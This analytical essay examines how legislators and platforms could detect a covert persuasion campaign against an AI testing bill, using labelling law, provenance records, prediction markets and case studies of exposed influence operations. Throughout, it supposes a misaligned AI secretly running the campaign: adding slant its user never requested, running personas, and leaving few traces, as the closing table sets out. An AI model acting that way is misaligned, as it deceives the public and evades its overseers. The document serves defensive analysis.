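Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI developers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that systems already on the market have until December 2 to comply. Many models therefore didn't yet have to mark their output in early October. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. About 190 companies and organizations had signed the code of practice by the end of July, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). Signatories have until February 2, 2027, to make their detection tools work together.

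Anyone who uses AI to write about matters of public interest has a separate duty, with no grace period. They must label the text visibly unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, say the reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spell-check isn't enough. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible.

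If the legislature considering the testing bill were in the EU, the rule would probably apply as follows.

| AI-drafted text | Visible label required? |
|---|---|
| Newsletter that no human reviews | Yes |
| Newsletter whose author checks the substance and takes public responsibility | No |
| Newsletter that a private person writes as a hobby | No, because the Act excludes personal use |
| Op-ed that a newspaper's editor has checked and approved | No |
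| Background paper that an association sends privately to a few legislators | No, because it isn't published |

The exception for human review is reasonable for newspapers, but it suits this campaign very well, because the hospital story would pass the fact-check and then need no label. The duty to label in the first row belongs to the person or organization using the AI, so if a misaligned AI started a newsletter without its operator's knowledge, nobody who knew about the newsletter would have a duty to label it.

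Orrick notes that, under the guidelines, developers must design AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and to identify the person they are acting for. That would expose a lobbyist who sent an agent into a professional forum. But a misaligned agent could comply by accurately naming its user while pursuing a goal the user knew nothing about.

Several US states also have rules, and California's are the closest comparison. In 2025 the state amended its AI Transparency Act to start on August 2, 2026. The act requires large AI developers to put provenance information in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. Starting January 1, 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to show users any provenance data they find. Its rules for new cameras start on January 1, 2028. An assessor should check whether lawmakers have since moved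 those dates. An older California law, in force since 2019, bans bots that hide what they are to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It probably wouldn't apply to the testing bill, because the vote on that bill takes place in a legislature.

### Adding interests to the record

The campaign hides its purpose and coordination, so a record that covered them would be more useful. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* already provides part of the mechanism by letting a named person or organization sign a statement about their relationship to a file. The researcher could use something similar to declare who funded her article and which AI model drafted it.

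A signature would prove only that the signer made the declaration, so somebody else would have to check whether it was true. An auditor could compare a declaration of funding with the signer's accounts, and a lobbying registrar could compare it with the association's filings. Neither would find a discrepancy if the AI had offered its help for free. The declaration would then be complete and honest but would omit the AI, which has the most at stake.

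The AI's developer could verify more, because it can keep logs. It could certify which model wrote a draft and what instructions it received, and let an independent auditor inspect the details without making them public. The instructions show what the human wanted, so they would expose an operator who had told the model to undermine the bill. But they would look innocent if the researcher had only asked for an article on medical technology and the model had added the slant itself.

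A list of what the model read would probably help more. If the logs show that it opened the full test report and then mentioned only the harmless alarm, a reviewer can see the omission without guessing at a motive. The developer is also the only party likely to know that the same model drafted forty submissions. But the developer has an interest in the bill too, and its logs contain customers' private work. The auditor should therefore be independent and see only the logs needed to answer the question. Such logs may not exist for a model that anyone can download and run.

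Requiring all this for every post would expose whistleblowers and burden people who only wanted help with their grammar. A public consultation is a better place to start because it has a clerk, a deadline and a limited number of contributors. The legislature could ask each organization to declare its funders and any AI drafting, then audit a random sample. If 20 of 400 submissions hid a funder or AI drafting, a sample of 50 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still need access to accounts and logs to recognize it.

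## Using prediction markets as a check on belief

Even an audited declaration of funding and AI use doesn't show whether outside testing is worth having. Prediction markets are one of Buterin's two leading examples of info defense. Traders with mistaken beliefs lose money to traders who know better, so people have a financial reason to find out what a message omitted. This defends fairly well against someone who tries to push a price away from the evidence, but poorly against a campaign that has persuaded the traders.

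### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if, by December 31, outside testers report a serious fault in a medical AI product that the developer's own tests missed. Otherwise it pays nothing. The price is 30 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 20 cents per contract, so she buys, and her purchases raise the price. Someone who puts it at 10% buys the opposite contract, which pays if no such report appears, and his purchases lower the price. Trading slows when nobody with money to spare thinks the price is wrong enough to bet on. Observers then read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance of such a report.

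That reading is only approximate. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, mention an argument by the economist Charles Manski that a price reveals only a wide range within which traders' average belief lies. In their own data on New York election betting from 1880 to 1944, candidates priced above 70 cents were almost certain to win, so those prices were too low. Other markets have done better. On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money, events priced near 40% have happened about 40% of the time, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

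A market on outside testing would also have to combine facts that different people hold. The testers know about the faults, for example, and the hospital's lawyers know about the contract dispute. A 1988 experiment suggested that markets can do this, but *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger replication mostly failed. A different market design did combine the information reliably.

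### What it costs to push a price

A contract about one obscure bill may attract so few traders that a buyer can't find a seller. Platforms can solve this with an automated market maker, software that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase. One common type uses the logarithmic scoring rule. Its sponsor chooses a number, b, that sets the liquidity, meaning how much money it takes to move the price. Raising the price from p to q costs

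b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

With b = $10,000, moving the price from 30% to 50% costs 10,000 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about $3,365, and gets the buyer about 8,473 contracts. If the true chance is 30%, those contracts are worth 0.3 × 8,473, or about $2,542 on average, so the buyer should expect to lose about $823. An informed trader who pushes the price back to 30% should expect to gain the same $823, so the manipulator in effect pays others to undo the manipulation.

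The expected loss grows in proportion to liquidity, and it grows again each time other traders restore the price.

| What the campaign does | Expected loss, b = $10,000 | Expected loss, b = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the price from 30% to 50% once | $823 | $8,228 |
| Repeats the push weekly for 18 months | about $64,000 | about $642,000 |
| Repeats the push daily for 18 months | about $451,000 | about $4.5 million |

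The last two rows assume that other traders bring the price back to 30% each time. Providing liquidity can also cost the defender money. If the contract opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose up to b × ln 2, or about $6,931 in the smaller market.

In Hanson and Oprea's model (*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, 2009), a manipulator whose target price is uncertain can make prices more accurate on average, because the chance to profit from the manipulator's trades gives other people a reason to become informed. This works only if someone notices the opportunity and the information is available.

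### What happened when people pushed

Rhode and Strumpf cite laboratory markets run by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which manipulators couldn't make prices less accurate as forecasts. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) later presented laboratory evidence that markets are not robust to manipulation. The field evidence is also divided.

| Market | The push | How long it lasted |
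|---|---|---|
| New York election betting, 1880–1944 | 19 alleged manipulations, apart from bluffs and sham bets | Usually a few days |
| Iowa Electronic Markets, 2000 | 11 planned trades totaling $3,116 | Half gone in two hours, all within twelve, on average |
| TradeSports, 2004 | One trader cut the price of a Bush victory from 54 to 10 in three minutes | Less than an hour |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | 5-point pushes in randomly chosen markets | More than half remained after 60 days |

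The first three rows come from Rhode and Strumpf. In the Iowa experiment, one of them placed the bets himself and used the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the trades contained no information about the election. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, which should have made manipulation easier. The New York evidence is weaker because it relies on accusations in newspapers. With state and city races added to the presidential ones, prices there were still elevated five days after alleged Democratic manipulation, which is a small warning for anyone checking a market on an obscure bill.

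Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment. They randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to a 5-point push up, a 5-point push down or no trade. The 10-point gap between the pushed groups shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Each push cost at most 200 units of Manifold's currency, worth a $2 donation to charity, because the researchers had excluded markets that would cost more to move. A follow-up in 110 real-money markets also found that pushes faded but were still visible after six days.

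These results probably differ because of how many people were watching. The presidential markets were among the most closely followed of their time, while the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders. In the experiment's markets with more traders than the median, other traders had undone 33% of the push after a week, compared with 17% in the rest. A contract on the testing bill would probably resemble the quieter markets. If other traders undid only a quarter of the campaign's 20-point push each week, the average in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, the price would slip from 50% to 45%. Restoring it each week for eighteen months would cost the campaign about $28,000 in expected losses, a small budget for influencing national legislation, instead of the $64,000 in the table.

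A manipulator may need to move the price only briefly. The 2004 attack on TradeSports used about $20,000 and got coverage in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. An assessor who publishes a market price should therefore use an average over several weeks, which a three-minute plunge would barely change.

It can also be hard to tell a manipulator from someone who is just confident. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) had to examine individual transactions over two years to study possible manipulation of Intrade's 2012 presidential market. In 2024, a French trader used several Polymarket accounts to bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump, and many observers suspected that he was trying to make Trump look stronger. He said he thought the polls were wrong, and he made a large profit when Trump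 won. His bets would have raised the price in the same way if his aim had been propaganda.

### When the traders believe the story

Unlike a manipulator, who buys contracts at a price he knows is wrong, a persuasion campaign can move a prediction market without spending anything on it, because the traders it persuades buy at a price they believe is right. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that people might be able to move prices just by leaving the right comments, but they leave this for future research. A newsletter that traders have trusted for a year would have more influence than comments.

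Suppose the true chance that testers report a serious fault is 60%, but readers of the retired engineer's newsletter put it at 20% and dominate the trading. A former tester who has read the whole public record thinks the price is too low. With b = $10,000, she can push it from 20% to 60% for $6,931, with an expected profit of $3,819. The newsletter's readers think the new price is absurd and push it back to 20%. With $50,000, she can do this seven times. After that, the price stays at 20%, and she has to wait for the event to collect her winnings.

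To an outsider, this looks the same as a healthy market defeating a manipulator. In both cases, a single trader repeatedly makes large bets and the crowd repeatedly moves the price back. Quick recovery from a shock is therefore evidence that traders agree with one another, but the assessor needs other evidence that they are right.

When a question resolves, the persuaded traders lose money, so they have less to bet next time, and other people can see their record. If it resolves after the vote on the testing bill, this comes too late to affect that vote. Running many questions that resolve quickly can help earlier, because a group that keeps losing on small questions in the spring will have less influence on prices in the autumn.

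The people best placed to correct the price may also be unable to trade. According to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) treats trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source as fraud. A tester who had signed a confidentiality agreement with the hospital's supplier could break the law by betting on what she found. The rule protects the supplier, but it also keeps the price from reflecting the facts that the campaign omits.

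In several 2026 cases, people allegedly traded on inside information. US prosecutors charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026). A Google engineer allegedly made more than $1 million from advance knowledge of the company's list of most-searched people. A former White House teleprompter operator agreed to pay more than $172,000 to settle charges that he bet on the president's speeches, according to The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026). Such trades are unfair to the other side, but they usually move prices toward the truth, so they are less worrying than persuasion when markets are used to check beliefs.

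The case of George Santos, a former member of Congress, is closer to a persuasion campaign. The CFTC charged him with manipulation, alleging that he made misleading statements about whether he would attend the State of the Union address while trading contracts on his attendance. The case has since settled. Platforms also police their own markets, and Utah Public Radio's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) describes some of Polymarket's efforts. But investigators usually start with suspicious trades, and a campaign that only persuades traders makes no trades of its own.

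### AI traders with the same blind spot

AI traders could make a thin market more liquid and correct careless mistakes within seconds, but they could also fill it with correlated errors. Suppose 100 trading programs, run by 100 different owners, all use one of two language models. Both models have learned from the same trade press, where the campaign has placed its stories for a year, and both underestimate how often outside tests find faults. The 100 programs may then add only two opinions to the market. They also make its price harder to correct, because the former tester has to outbid all of them.

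This undermines the protections that Rasooly and Rozzi found. Their markets recovered faster when they had more traders, and also seemed to when another forecasting site, Metaculus, covered the same question. Other traders undid 47% of the push within a week in the markets Metaculus covered, compared with 23% in the rest, though chance could explain a difference of that size. An outside forecast helps because it gives traders a reason to doubt the price. If AI forecasters on the other site use the same models and read the same newsletter, their agreement with the price is very little evidence that it is right.

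An assessor can test for this using questions that have already resolved. She would give each model only material published before the event, ask it for a probability, and check whether the models made their worst mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction. She could then repeat the test on open questions about outside testing, with and without giving the models the engineer's newsletter. If removing the newsletter moves every model's forecast by 15 points, the market depends heavily on one source. The platform should also disclose what share of trading comes from automated accounts and, where it can find out, which models they use.

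### Who decides what happened

Traders bet on how a contract will resolve, which doesn't always match what happened. In 2026, Polymarket users bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. It sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but only disclosed the sale on June 1. Polymarket said the confirmation had come too late to count. Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reported that "No" was trading at 99.8 cents while the dispute awaited a final vote. Anyone who took that price to mean a 99.8% chance that Strategy hadn't sold any bitcoin would have been badly wrong.

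Polymarket settles such disputes through an outside system called UMA. A proposed answer stands unless someone challenges it, and repeated challenges lead to a vote in which people who hold more of UMA's tokens have more votes. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that in most disputed markets the ten largest holders cast more than half the votes. It also found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. Bitcoinist, citing the same investigation, reported more than 1,150 disputed markets since the start of 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

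Vague wording causes many disputes. A $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in June over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A contract on outside testing would have the same problem unless its rules defined "serious fault".

The source used to settle the market matters even more. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes a market on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. Its rules relied on a tracking website that showed more than $3 billion, but Protos says the figure was based on the department's own false claims. A market on AI faults that relied on developers' annual reports would have the same weakness. Traders would make money by predicting what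 developers admit, and the price would make self-testing look excellent.

### Which beliefs about the bill a market can price

The campaign promotes several beliefs, and only some of them correspond to a question that a market can settle.

| What the campaign wants people to believe | Possible contract | Can a market check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests only raise false alarms | Testers report a serious fault by December 31 that the developer missed | Yes, if the results become public |
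| The bill is doomed | The legislature passes it by June 30 | Yes, but the answer doesn't show whether the bill is a good idea |
| AI won't cause a disaster for decades | An AI accident kills 1,000 people by 2050 | Poorly |
| Outside testing would do more harm than good | Serious incidents within two years, if the bill passes and if it fails | Only partly |
| Catching faults isn't worth an eleven-week wait | None | No |

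The contract on the bill's vote would probably attract the most money, and an assessor could easily misuse it. If the campaign wins over legislators, the bill's chances fall and so should the price. The lower price would correctly reflect the campaign's success, but it would not show that legislators had changed their minds for bad reasons.

Distant events are hard to price because money spent on a contract can't earn a return elsewhere. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar in ten years if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the event's true chance is 70%. The contract pays 70 cents on average, but 60 cents invested at 4% a year would grow to about 89 cents. Nobody has a financial reason to correct the price unless the platform pays interest on the money it holds. If the same contract paid in one year, the 60 cents would grow to only about 62 cents elsewhere, so buying it would be worthwhile.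 Rasooly and Rozzi acknowledge that very distant questions may be relatively easy to manipulate, but left them out of their experiment because they are less typical of other platforms.

Estimating a policy's effects with prediction markets requires a pair of conditional contracts. For a bill, one contract covers serious AI incidents if it passes, and the other covers them if it fails. The platform refunds all bets on the contract whose condition doesn't occur. The difference between the two prices can be a badly wrong estimate of the bill's effect, even if the traders are perfectly informed.

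Suppose there is a 50% chance that current AI models are dangerous. Without a safety bill, the chance of a serious incident is 40% if they are dangerous and 10% if they aren't. The bill would cut either figure by a quarter, to 30% or 7.5%. Legislators see early signs of danger, so the bill has an 80% chance of passing if the models are dangerous and a 20% chance if they aren't. An accurate prediction market would then price an incident at 25.5% if the bill passes and 16% if it fails. The bill lowers the risk in both cases, but incidents look more likely with it because legislators are more likely to pass it when the models are dangerous. An AI-run persona could report both prices accurately and still mislead readers into thinking the bill raises the risk.

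Random assignment would fix this. If a regulator randomly chose 40 of 80 products for outside testing, a contract on the difference in faults or delays between the two groups would measure the effect of testing. A legislature can't randomly assign a national law, but it could authorize a pilot like this before the main vote.

Prediction markets can't resolve value judgments. A market might help establish how long outside tests take and how many faults they find, but people still have to decide how much delay they would accept to catch a fault.

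### Choosing the questions

An assessor should start with factual claims that the campaign's conclusion depends on. For the testing bill, these would include claims about how often outside testers find faults that developers missed, how many of their alarms prove harmless, and how much delay the testing causes. Each market question should resolve before the vote, using a source that neither the developers nor the campaign controls. The resolution rules should cover awkward cases, such as a fault that testers find before the deadline but publish afterward.

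Twenty small questions test the traders' accuracy better than one big one. Suppose their average price is 30%, so about six should resolve as "Yes". If 12 do, the traders probably underestimated the chance of faults, because with accurate prices, 12 or more would resolve as "Yes" only about one time in 200. That calculation treats the questions as independent, so they should concern different products and testers. If each question used b = $10,000 and opened at 50%, the sponsor could lose at most about $139,000 on all 20.

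She should also ask a few people to make forecasts after reading the full record but without seeing the market price. A persistent gap between their estimates and the market's, together with a run of lopsided results, would be the clearest sign that the campaign had influenced the traders. An opinion poll couldn't reveal this, because it measures what people believe without checking those beliefs against events.

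Heavy trading across a platform is weak evidence that any one of its markets is hard to manipulate. People had bet more than $260 billion on Kalshi in 2026 by early October, according to NPR's *Kalshi taps former FBI agent to fight against money laundering* (2026), but a contract on one technical bill could still have only a few dozen traders. More useful figures are the number of independent traders on each question and the cost of moving its price by 10 points.

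### Whether anyone listens

Betting prices can attract attention. Newspapers quoted the New York betting odds almost daily in October of election years, and in 1916 Democrats claimed that wagers on Wall Street were swaying farmers upstate. Kalshi says that banks and hedge funds now use its markets. But a trader who uses a price to make money has different incentives from a legislator who has already taken a public stand on a bill.

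In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants played managers who could base decisions on market prices. The managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Merely suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated anything. A campaign might therefore only need to remind legislators of real insider-trading cases from 2026 to make them distrust an accurate price on outside testing.

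A track record is the best answer to that suspicion. Legislators' aides could see how earlier questions about outside testing turned out, along with the price on the current one. To test whether this has any effect, the assessor could ask aides for their estimates before and after they see the price. If their estimates barely change, the market isn't protecting the vote, even if it is accurate.

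## Looking for the operation behind the messages

Investigators go after the operation behind the messages. Notes, provenance records and prediction markets would all leave the campaign on the testing bill running. But if investigators could show that one system shaped forty submissions to the consultation, the clerk could count them as one opinion, and readers of the retired engineer's newsletter would learn whose interests it serves. Exposure works even when everything the campaign says is true. So far, though, investigators have mostly caught people who used AI, and many of the mistakes that gave them away were made by the people, not the AI.

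### The traces an operation leaves

Companies that host accounts keep records of phone numbers, payments, devices and logins. Two personas who never mention each other may share a payment card or a server, which strangers rarely do. Some of this information is public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes a supposed American freelance writer whose X account had connected through an app for West Asia. Instagram labeled his account on its platform as based in Iran.

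Timing can link accounts that share no records. The Jerusalem Post reported that researchers at Clemson University studied three separate Iranian campaigns that all turned to wartime propaganda when war broke out with Israel and the United States. Accounts can also be linked if they post the same text, such as a whole copied article or an odd phrase, or if they habitually give the same crowd notes similar ratings.

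Leaked documents and the AI developer's logs can reveal more, because they may show what the operators intended. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, which no platform would find in a post. The developer may also see an operation before anyone else does. According to the radio station WDBO, Anthropic says it may see one "while the operation is still being built", whereas social media companies can detect it only once its posts are circulating.

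### Memos to the boss

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian group, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, its members produced some fake material with AI but seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about their work.

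One of these reports described a scheme in Peru. The operators posed as a regional education authority and got some schools to organize activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. The story reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested in response an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. A fact-checker who phoned the school would have confirmed that the event took place, but the school had been deceived about who asked for it.

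The group also ran a research organization, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader called Mia Clark. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators tricked local people into working there, interviewing experts and writing reports. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the center, many with original research. The center is the closest known match for the campaign on the testing bill, which also uses real people who don't know whom they are helping.

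A reader of one of those articles would have had little reason for suspicion. The operators revealed much more in reports they generated with ChatGPT, where they discussed wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI concluded from these discussions that the Russians probably controlled the center and weren't just employees or observers.

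Other groups have made the same mistake. The people behind Sneer Review, a Chinese operation, used OpenAI's tools to write a performance review of their own work. The review closely matched their accounts' activity on social media, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user also asked it to edit status reports that revealed a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

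Memos like these are better evidence of who ran an operation than of what it achieved. OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything the Russians claimed, and the Russians had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI still rated Dark Clark 5 on the Brookings Breakout Scale, higher than it had rated any earlier operation. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. But the rating rests partly on politicians' public reactions, and a far-right politician's denunciation of Bandera's admirers may not reflect any change of opinion. DiResta cautions that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

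### Invented authors and borrowed names

The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under the names of seven invented journalists. That is fifteen months, almost as long as the campaign on the testing bill. The operators had ChatGPT compare drafts with each outlet's submission requirements and then write an email to the editor. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, one article reached a local US newspaper through an organization that had supplied the paper for years, so the publisher didn't verify the writer's identity.

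The articles did better than the group's social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2 on the same scale, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Defenders therefore have reason to check contributors to newspapers and consultations at least as carefully as social media accounts.

The International Burke Institute faked its authority less carefully. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to the institute's website, which claimed to represent a community of experts based in Israel. The investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked had been copied from elsewhere. The site credited a paper on migration to a professor of food science. A report on Germany called the country's "traffic light" coalition government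 "the Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light. The site also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, so emailing any one of them would have been enough to raise suspicion.

Covert campaigns have also targeted AI policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, both probably from China. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* covers The Wire by Acutus, a website where software drafted the articles, reviewed them and asked real people for quotes under fake bylines. One recipient found the questions loaded and noticed that the "reporter" would accept only written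 answers. He forwarded the email to the head of an AI safety nonprofit, who ran it and the site's archive of 94 articles through an AI detector. The detector rated 69% of the articles as entirely machine-generated. It was used to check a suspicion someone already had, which is easier than searching the whole internet for such sites.

### Personas for hire, a leak and an experiment

In 2025 Anthropic exposed a business that ran political personas for clients. The operators used Claude to keep more than 100 personas consistent across platforms and languages, with a structured file recording each one's activity and changing political position. Candid.Technology's *Anthropics Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reports that the operators ran at least four campaigns. The activity resembled state-sponsored work, but Anthropic found no link to a state.

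SoftwarePlaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that Anthropic's researchers considered this patient approach harder to detect than a short burst of viral posts. A platform would have seen only the accounts on its own site. But the operators had a model maintain the file that linked all the personas, and the model's developer could investigate how people used the model.

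In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described a cache of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. By their account, GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, and designed a system for producing personas that adapt to their targets. The company denied building such a bot network. Vinci notes in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* that GoLaxy has advertised its technology. Sales material, like the Russians' memos, is meant to impress someone, so the documents are stronger evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of its results.

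The University of Zurich case comes closest to showing what happens when nobody makes a revealing mistake. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Forum members awarded the accounts more than 100 "deltas", the forum's mark for a changed view.

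The forum's moderators learned of the experiment because the researchers told them, after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish their results after an outcry over experimenting on people without their consent. Reddit said its own systems had caught many of the fake accounts, but the rest had argued with strangers for months on a forum whose members enjoy looking for flaws in arguments.

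### How much depended on mistakes

The table lists the main revealing evidence in each of nine cases, which may not be what first drew the investigators' attention.

| Operation | Revealing evidence | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | Performance review | Operators' mistake |
| Chinese law enforcement case | Status reports | Operators' mistake |
| Burke Institute | Copied articles, bad translations | Operators' mistake |
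| Dark Clark | Memos to superiors | Operators' mistake |
| The Wire by Acutus | Odd interview request | Mistake by the operators' software |
| Iranian journalists | Drafts and pitches, location labels | Use of a monitored AI service |
| Personas for hire | Use of Claude to manage the personas | Use of a monitored AI service |
| GoLaxy | Internal documents | Leak |
| Zurich experiment | The researchers' own disclosure | Voluntary |

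Operators' mistakes account for five of the nine exposures. That classification is debatable, because an operator who writes memos in ChatGPT is also using a monitored service, so the exposure could be credited to monitoring instead. Either way, the published accounts don't attribute any of the nine to analysis of the messages' arguments. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda* describes a similar, older case in which operators in 2024 accidentally posted the AI system's own messages along with their propaganda.

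The public record is poor evidence that most covert operators are careless, because it contains only operations that somebody caught or that their own members revealed. Suppose there are 100 operations, half of them careless and half careful, and investigators catch 60% of the careless ones and 4% of the careful ones. The record then contains 30 careless operations and two careful ones, so about 94% of the known cases are careless. Of the 68 operations that nobody caught, 48 are careful.

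These numbers are only an illustration. With a different set of assumptions, the 68 could be 5.

### A good detector in a large crowd

A platform could try scanning every account so that it doesn't have to rely on mistakes. Suppose it has a million accounts, 1,000 of them run by AI, and a detector that catches 95% of the AI accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
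|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accounts run by AI | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 other accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The platform now has 10,940 flagged accounts, and only 8.7% of them are run by AI. The detector is accurate, but there are 999 ordinary accounts for every AI account, so even a small error rate means it flags far more ordinary accounts than AI ones. If the platform suspended every account on the list, it would silence more than ten people for every AI account it removed. Some of those people would be writing about the testing bill, so the suspensions could damage that debate about as much as a misaligned AI could with its own 1,000 accounts.

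The campaign's accounts would also be a small share of the true alarms, since many AI accounts post sports scores or advertise shoes. If the campaign ran 40 of the 1,000 AI accounts, the detector would flag 38 of them, which is about one in every 290 flagged accounts.

A second, independent check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the platform looks for shared payment or login records among the flagged accounts, and this check flags 80% of the AI accounts and 1% of the others. That leaves 760 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 88% of the list is now correct. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the first one flags people who polish their English with AI, and the second also looks at writing style, the same innocent people may fail both. A detection rate alone doesn't show how many flagged accounts are false alarms, so an assessor should ask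 a vendor what share of flagged accounts on a real platform turned out to be AI accounts, and who the others were.

### What the swarm researchers propose

In January 2026, 22 researchers published a policy paper in *Science*, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues). It defines a swarm as a group of AI personas that coordinate continuously, learn which messages work and keep to one storyline across thousands of profiles. According to SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You'll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You* (2026), swarms could enter real communities, build credibility over time and create the impression that everyone agrees. Each persona could write in its own style, which would make repeated text a weaker clue to coordination. Nobody has yet fully built such a swarm on a large scale.

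An earlier preprint of the paper proposed that platforms run dashboards at all times to detect swarms, flagging accounts that act together more than chance would explain. Before elections, platforms would test their defenses against realistic simulated swarms, and outsiders would audit the results. AI companies would watermark output and test their models for persuasion risk. An "AI Influence Observatory" backed by the United Nations would oversee the effort.

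The dashboards should work best against a swarm whose accounts act together, such as hundreds pushing the same view within a week. They would have much less evidence to detect the campaign on the testing bill, in which forty personas each post a few times a week, mostly about other things. Simulated swarms are a good idea, but a detector trained on them may learn to catch only the kinds of swarm its designers imagined.

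The observatory addresses a more basic problem, which is that the newspaper, the clerk and each AI developer see only their own harmless-looking part of the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use different AI models at different stages. The observatory can help only if it can pool evidence from different companies. The main difficulty is privacy, since the shared evidence would include records of many innocent people, which a government could use to hunt for critics.

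### If no human runs the campaign

One in four foreign disinformation operations detected by the EU's diplomatic service in 2025 involved AI tools. *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (Mako, 2026) predicts that AI agents that pursue a goal with little human involvement will make campaigns much harder to trace. How much harder depends on which of the usual traces come from the people running a campaign and which come from the work of running it.

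| Trace | If a misaligned AI ran the campaign alone |
|---|---|
| Memos, wage lists and performance reviews | Largely absent, because no boss has to be impressed |
| Leaks by staff | Absent, except from people the AI had recruited |
| Translation errors and office hours | Mostly absent |
| Payments and computing use | Present, but possibly in an innocent customer's name |
| Stored plans and records of personas | Probably present in some form |
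| The developer's logs | Present if the model runs on the developer's servers |

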